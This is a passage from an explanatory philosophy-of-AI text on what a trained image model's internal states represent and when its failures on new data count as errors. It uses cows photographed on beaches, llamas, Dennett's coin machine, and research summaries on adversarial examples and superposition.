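The difficulty also arises with ordinary sentences. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes learned to tell true from false on simple affirmative statements. When they read from layers 4 to 10 of a model, they got negated statements almost exactly the wrong way round. (A *layer* is one of the steps in which a model processes its input.) The same kind of probe classified negated statements correctly when it read from the middle layers. The early layers may only carry information about whether the words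 in a statement belong together. That matches truth for affirmative statements but not for negated ones, since "Paris is not in France" is false but contains all the words of the true sentence "Paris is in France".

Probes therefore can't easily settle what the image model's "dog" state represents. If every dog in the photographs wore a collar, a probe trained on those photographs would have the same confound as the model. With photographs of dogs without collars, we could find out whether the activations carry information about dogs apart from collars. To find out whether the model relies on information about dogs or collars, we would also have to change the activations, as in the Othello-GPT experiments.

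## Which failures on new data count as errors

Suppose a company trains an image model to tell cows from camels, using 1,000 photographs of each, with every cow on grass and every camel on sand. The company then shows it 20 photographs of cows on a beach, and it labels 18 of them "camel". As with the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun, two properties that always occurred together in training no longer do. Anyone who used the model would call the 18 labels mistakes, but whether the model has misrepresented the cows depends on what its "camel" state means. If it means "camel", the model was wrong 18 times, but if it means "sand", the state was correct each time, because every photograph contained sand.

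The "sand" reading has the odd consequence that the model would have misrepresented only the two photographs it labeled correctly. If the "camel" state means "sand", the "cow" state presumably means "grass", but it occurred for the other two cows, which were on a beach with no grass.

### Three ways to fail

When people say that a model made an error, they may mean that:

- it *misrepresented* something, because one of its states occurred and the state's content didn't fit what was there;
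- it gave an *unwanted result*, which its makers or users would have liked to avoid;
- it was *unreliable*, because its outputs matched the facts less often than they should have.

A model can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others. If its "camel" state means "sand", the model gave 18 unwanted results, but that state misrepresented nothing. The model works badly for its users on either reading, and they can find this out by counting wrong labels, without a theory of content.

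A system can also misrepresent something while doing exactly what it was built to do. In 1984 the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg asked why so many animals, from fish to humans, are very sensitive to patterns with a vertical line of symmetry. He suggested that before there were churches and suspension bridges, almost the only thing that looked like this was another animal facing you. Suppose a fish flees whenever its symmetry detector fires, and one day it flees from a piece of coral. If the detector's state means "something is looking at me", the fish has misrepresented the coral. But the detector is working as natural selection favored, since a false alarm does the fish little harm and a missed predator may kill it.

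A true representation can still be unreliable. If the model recognizes camels only by the sand, it is right about a camel in the desert, but it would have given the same answer about a cow there. A state can also be consistently wrong, as in Mendelovici's color example, where every experience of red might be wrong in the same way.

### Camels or sand

Whether the 18 cows count as errors depends on the account of content. On Dretske's 1981 account, content depends on what caused the state in training, where the probability of a camel, given the state, was 1, and so was the probability of sand. His requirement of digital form favors the narrowest content, "camel on sand", which makes all 18 occurrences errors because no camel was there. But by his test for water and oxygen, the state means "sand", because on the beach the model responded to sand without camels 18 times out of 20. None of the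 18 is then an error.

If training gives a state its function, that function depends on why training kept the state. Training kept it because it lowered the loss, and it lowered the loss equally because the photographs contained camels and because they contained sand. The label "camel" doesn't show that the camels were what mattered, because the loss uses labels only to tell the classes apart. If the labelers had sorted the same photographs into "desert" and "meadow", training could have produced exactly the same parameters.

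In *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, Rupert (1999) argues that a state refers to the natural kind that causes it most efficiently. Suppose the state occurred for 990 of the 1,000 camels in training and for none of the cows. If we include the beach, the efficiency of camels is 990/1,000, or 0.990, and that of cows is 18/1,020, or about 0.018. So the state refers to camels, and the 18 labels are errors. Sand is close behind camels at 1,008/1,020, or about 0.988. Suppose the model then meets 20 camels on grass and the state occurs for 2 of them. The efficiency of camels falls to 992/1,020, or about 0.973, while that of sand stays the same. If sand is a natural kind, the state now refers to sand, and the 18 labels on the beach were correct.

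Sand may not be a natural kind, since geologists define it by grain size, whatever the grains are made of. Adams and Aizawa (2021), in *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, question whether Rupert needs the restriction to natural kinds to solve the disjunction problem, given his other assumptions. In this example, though, the restriction can determine whether the model made 18 errors or none.

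Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory implies the opposite if the model relies only on sand. Camels would stop triggering the state if the model couldn't detect sand, but sand would still trigger it if the model couldn't detect camels. Camels therefore trigger the state only because sand does, and the state means "sand". Developers could check this by editing the sand out of some photographs and the camels out of others. If they found that either a hump or a sandy background was enough to trigger the state, neither link would depend on the other, and the theory wouldn't give the state a single content.

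If the model's content comes from an outside source, such as the people who labeled the photographs, the 18 labels are errors because those people meant camels. The users would expect this verdict, but as with SmartCredit, it is more convincing for the model's label than for the model's internal state.

### New camels and new animals

A camel on grass is also new to the model. If the "camel" state means "camel" and occurs in response, it is correct, even though no camel on grass appeared in training. A state that could be right only about the original 1,000 photographs would be useless, since the point of learning is to apply what we learned to new cases. So a distribution shift doesn't by itself produce errors. The state is wrong only if the new thing doesn't fit its content.

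It is harder to explain why the content should extend to new camels in the way we expect. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects this kind of question with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Let "grue" mean green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald found so far is both green and grue, but nobody expects emeralds to look blue after that date. Similarly, every photograph of a camel in the training set fits both "camel" and "camel until the company releases the model, cow from then on". Only the first reading is sensible, but we can't tell why from the training record.

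Willard Van Orman Quine answered that evolution shaped us to notice properties like green because noticing them helped our ancestors. An image model has no such ancestors, but its design and training also make some rules easier to learn than others. The best test theory rules out a content like "camel before a certain date and cow after it" more directly, because no natural kind fits that description.

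How a system handles new cases is also evidence about what its states meant before. Geiger and colleagues imagine that a child who can compare pairs of faces is then asked to compare arrows pointing up and down. If the child succeeds, the same explanation covers both tasks. If the child fails, they would conclude that the child's state never represented sameness in general, but at most sameness within a limited range of things. So a failure on new cases can be evidence that we misdescribed what the state represents, rather than an error by the system.

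If we always responded to failure like this, nothing would ever be an error, and the disjunction problem would return. A sensible compromise is to count failures as errors when they are exceptions. If a model calls one cow in a thousand a camel, "camel" is still a good description of its state. If it calls 18 of 20 cows on a beach camels, "sand" is just as simple and predicts the model's answers much better. The drawback is that a regular mistake, such as taking every shrew for a mouse, may no longer count as one.

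Llamas raise a different problem. Suppose the developers photograph both animals on both surfaces, so that the model has to rely on the animals' appearance. In training, the model's "camel" state occurs for 950 of 1,000 camels and for no cows. The model is then shown photos of 10 llamas and labels 8 of them "camel". Llamas belong to the camel family, so we can't dismiss "member of the camel family" as an artificial content. The efficiency of that content is 958/1,010, or about 0.949, just below the 0.950 for "camel".

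The function view also leaves it unclear whether the model was wrong about the llamas. The training examples included only cows and camels, so responding to any large animal with a long neck would have lowered the loss as much as responding only to camels. If the state's function is to respond to any such animal, the model was right about the llamas.

The users got an unwanted result in any case. But the model could only answer "cow" or "camel", and neither would have been right. The makers left out a label that the job required, and without it, no improvement in what the model represents would have helped.

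### Different proportions and different labels

Sometimes the new data contain the same kinds of thing in different proportions. Suppose the model's "camel" state had also occurred for 20 of the 1,000 cows in training, and the company then installs the model in a dairy region with 20 camels and 1,000 cows. The model responds to the animals as it did in training.

| | Camels that trigger the state | Cows that trigger the state | Share of occurrences caused by camels |
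|---|---|---|---|
| Training (1,000 camels, 1,000 cows) | 950 | 20 | about 98% |
| Dairy region (20 camels, 1,000 cows) | 19 | 20 | about 49% |

Each cow is as likely as before to trigger the state, but more than half of the things the model labels "camel" are now cows. The model has not changed, but it has become an unreliable guide to where the camels are. On most accounts, it was wrong about 20 cows in training and is wrong about 20 more on the new data. On Dretske's 1981 account, the state means "camel or cow" because cows also triggered it in training, so the model is never wrong in either place.

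The meaning of a label can also change. Suppose a model learned to label both one-humped and two-humped animals "camel". The users then decide that "camel" will cover only the two-humped kind and that one-humped animals will be "dromedaries". The model still labels a dromedary "camel", which the users no longer want. But the model's internal state has the same history and causes as before, so on most accounts that state still correctly represents the animal as a camel in the older, broader sense, and the model hasn't misrepresented anything.

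Defenders of the outside-source view must also decide which people give the labels their meaning. The answer is true if the labels get their meaning from the people who labeled the training photographs, and false if they get it from the people who use the model today. Defenders could say that a label keeps its old meaning until someone retrains the model, but many of us would read a label on a screen in its current sense.

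### Images altered to fool a model

People can also alter an input on purpose. In a well-known example, researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and a network labeled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers first assumed that such inputs, called *adversarial examples*, fooled networks because the networks had learned accidental details of their training photographs.

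Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the networks had learned something useful. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They took an ordinary photograph, for example of a dog, and chose a new label for it, such as "cat".
2. They altered the photograph slightly, so that an ordinary network labeled it "cat" although it still looked like a dog to people.
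3. They did this for a whole set of photographs and kept the new labels.
4. They trained a new network on the altered photographs and tested it on ordinary ones.

The new training set would look mislabeled to a person. But a network trained on it correctly labeled 63.3% of ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object. Guessing would get 10% right, and a network trained on the original photographs got 95.3%. In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so that every dog was labeled a cat, for example. A network that learned these labels from the features people see would get ordinary photographs wrong, but the network trained on this version still got 43.7% right.

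The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues call these *non-robust features*. If y is the correct label, either 1 or −1, and f(x) is the strength of a pattern in a photograph x, the pattern is useful when the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It isn't robust if a small change to each photograph can bring that average down to zero or below. For example, if the average is 0.3 and the worst permitted change lowers it by 0.5, it becomes −0.2 and the pattern points to the wrong label on average.

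If this is right, an altered photograph of a cow, like a photograph of a cow on a beach, contains a pattern that went with camels in training, but people can't see the pattern in the altered one. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. So one could say that the model detected the pattern correctly, and that we call its answer a mistake only because we don't use the pattern ourselves. Ilyas and colleagues didn't claim that all adversarial examples work this way.

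Buckner accepts that the patterns are more than noise but doubts that they must be real features of the things in the photographs. They could be *artifacts*, which are useful for prediction but are partly a product of the process that detects them. Lens flare, for example, shows where the light was, but the lens is as responsible for it as the light. When Buckner lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through one forest on his cycling route used to give him visual migraines, which he had nowhere else in the country. A migraine was therefore a perfect sign that he was in that forest, though it wasn't a feature of the forest.

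He also warns against dismissing a pattern because we can't see it. Some birds see color contrasts in plumage that most people can't, and these contrasts may matter in choosing a mate. Whether something is an artifact can also depend on our purposes. J. J. Abrams, for example, deliberately filled his *Star Trek* film with lens flares. Buckner also suggests asking whether changing the pattern would change anything else. Treating his migraine, for example, would have changed nothing about the forest.

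Buckner adds that people usually make adversarial images only to produce disagreement between humans and networks, so there is usually no fact about what the images depict. That seems right for images made from scratch that look like nonsense to us. It is less convincing for the altered photo of a cow, because the photo was taken of a cow, and changing a few pixels doesn't make it a picture of something else.

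Newer work suggests that an alteration may not need to contain any pattern that went with camels. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. The features then overlap, so activating one also slightly activates others. In a made-up example, the "camel" state overlaps by 0.05 with each of 50 other states. An ordinary photograph activates three of them at a strength of 0.4 and adds 3 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.06 to the "camel" state, which is too little to matter. An attacker who activates all 50 at that strength adds 1, which might be as much as a real camel adds.

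Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied small networks with 100 features and only 20 units to represent them. The more the features overlapped, the easier the networks generally were to fool, and training the networks to resist attacks reduced the overlap. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they could test only whether resistance reduces overlap, and had to measure overlap indirectly. They conclude that this overlap, called superposition, is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one.

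In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the overlaps in a simple network to calculate the most effective alteration. A standard attack found alterations that pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical and random changes scored about 0. The researchers found the same kind of structure in image classifiers. Their results show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but the researchers don't claim that every vulnerable network has it.

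This affects whether the model's response to the altered cow counts as an error. If the alteration works through overlaps, it activates a combination of states that ordinary photographs don't produce. Training never kept the "camel" state because it responded to such combinations, so on the function view the model has misrepresented the cow.

There may be more than one kind of adversarial example. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) altered images to fool one network, then showed them to four others that differed only in their random seeds. If an alteration also changed the other networks' responses, they inferred that it exploited patterns in the data. If not, they attributed it to an *adversarial bug*, a flaw specific to the first network. Weak alterations often relied on bugs, while stronger ones relied mostly on patterns in the data.

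In another test, the researchers slightly cropped, rotated and recolored the altered images. Images from an ordinary attack kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Images designed to fool only one network kept the wrong label 3.9% of the time and returned to the right one 85.7% of the time. The researchers think most cases lie somewhere between the two kinds. They tested only small images.

Testing an alteration on other networks may not show which kind it is, though. Stevinson and colleagues found that as the overlaps in different networks became more alike, the share of successful attacks on one network that also worked on another rose from 5% to 98%. Networks that learn from similar data tend to develop similar overlaps. So if an alteration fools all five networks, it may have used a pattern that went with the label in training, or an overlap that all five share. Gorton and Lewis think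 overlaps could also explain why a network learned anything from the mislabeled photographs in the 2019 experiment.

### The verdicts side by side

The table lists what each account implies about the "camel" state. The first row covers the original model, and the other rows cover the model that learned from both backgrounds.

| New data | Dretske (1981) | Function view | Best test | Asymmetric dependence | Outside source |
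|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded properties come apart (cows on sand) | error by the training record, correct by the test for water | undecided | error | correct, if the model relies on sand | error |
| Kind absent from training (llamas) | error, or correct if unmet cases count | error, unless a long neck was what helped | error | error, if llamas only pass for camels | error |
| Changed frequencies (more cows) | correct, since cows triggered the state in training | error | error | error, if cows only pass for camels | error |
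| Changed label (dromedaries) | correct | correct | correct | correct | depends on whose use counts |
| Cow altered with a hidden pattern that went with camels | error by the training record, correct by the test for water | undecided | error | unclear, since the model has other ways to recognize camels | error |
| Cow altered through a blind spot of one network | error, or correct if unmet cases count | error | error | unclear, as with the electrode | error |

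The outside-source column is closest to what users would say, because users and labelers mostly mean the same things by "cow" and "camel". The best test agrees with it here, but only because the competing causes weren't natural kinds or happened to be a little less efficient. If all 10 llamas had triggered the state, it would have referred to llamas under that test, just as Nora's state referred to coyotes after she met one.

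### A coin machine in Panama

In the 1980s the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that cases like these don't always have a right answer. He imagined an American vending machine that goes into a certain state whenever someone inserts a quarter. Some metal discs of the right size and weight also trigger the state, and we say they fool the machine. According to Dennett, the machine detects quarters, rather than quarters or discs, only because the people who designed, own and use it intend it to.

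Now someone ships the machine to Panama. American mints made some of the quarter-balboas used there from the same blanks as quarters, so the machine can't tell the two apart. It accepts quarter-balboas and is useful there. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but its mistake is now accepting American quarters, which are the wrong coin in Panama.

Dennett asks when the state started to mean "quarter-balboa". He supposes that the machine has a counter, which reads 1,435,792 after ten years in America, and asks whether it would matter if nobody had reset it. He thinks the answer depends on why the machine is in Panama. If a Panamanian company chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and later ones count as correct once people notice that the machine is useful and start using it.

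When Dennett raised a case like this, Fodor replied that it was irrelevant because a machine has only the meaning we give it. Dretske also distinguished between people and machines, but he thought an artifact could acquire meaning of its own by learning, although it couldn't have any when it was first made. So he could treat a trained model differently from a coin machine, which never learned anything.

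Dennett thought that people are in the same position as the machine. Natural selection built us as engineers built the machine, and when the facts about selection and use leave more than one interpretation of our states well supported, no further fact settles what those states mean. He adapted an example from Hilary Putnam. Members of a tribe have a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. We show them acetylene, a related gas, and they call it "glug". Nothing in their past behavior or present dispositions favors "methane" over "gas of this general sort" as the meaning of the word. Dennett concluded that they were neither right nor wrong to call acetylene "glug", because there was nothing more to know about what they meant.

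This seems right about the tribe, and it is fairly easy to accept for the cows on the beach. If "camel" and "sand" are equally well supported, there is no fact about whether the model made 18 errors, though the developers can still say the labels were not what they wanted. Some interpretations remain unacceptable, since nothing in the model's training or use supports "cow" as the content of its "camel" state.

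This is harder to accept about ourselves, because most of us think we know whether we mean camels or sand, even if nobody else could find out. Dennett denied that we have this special access to what our thoughts mean. Kripke, who raised the puzzle about addition, found it bizarre to suggest that he lacked such access.

Dennett's answer about Panama also suggests how developers could better support one reading. Suppose the company had trained ten models on the original photographs, tested them all on camels without sand and sand without camels, and kept the one that responded to the animals. It would have chosen that model because it detects camels, much as the Panamanian company chose a machine that detects quarter-balboas. If the model later took a cow on a beach for a camel, we would have good reason to call this a misrepresentation. Fodor would say that this meaning came only from the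 company that chose the model.
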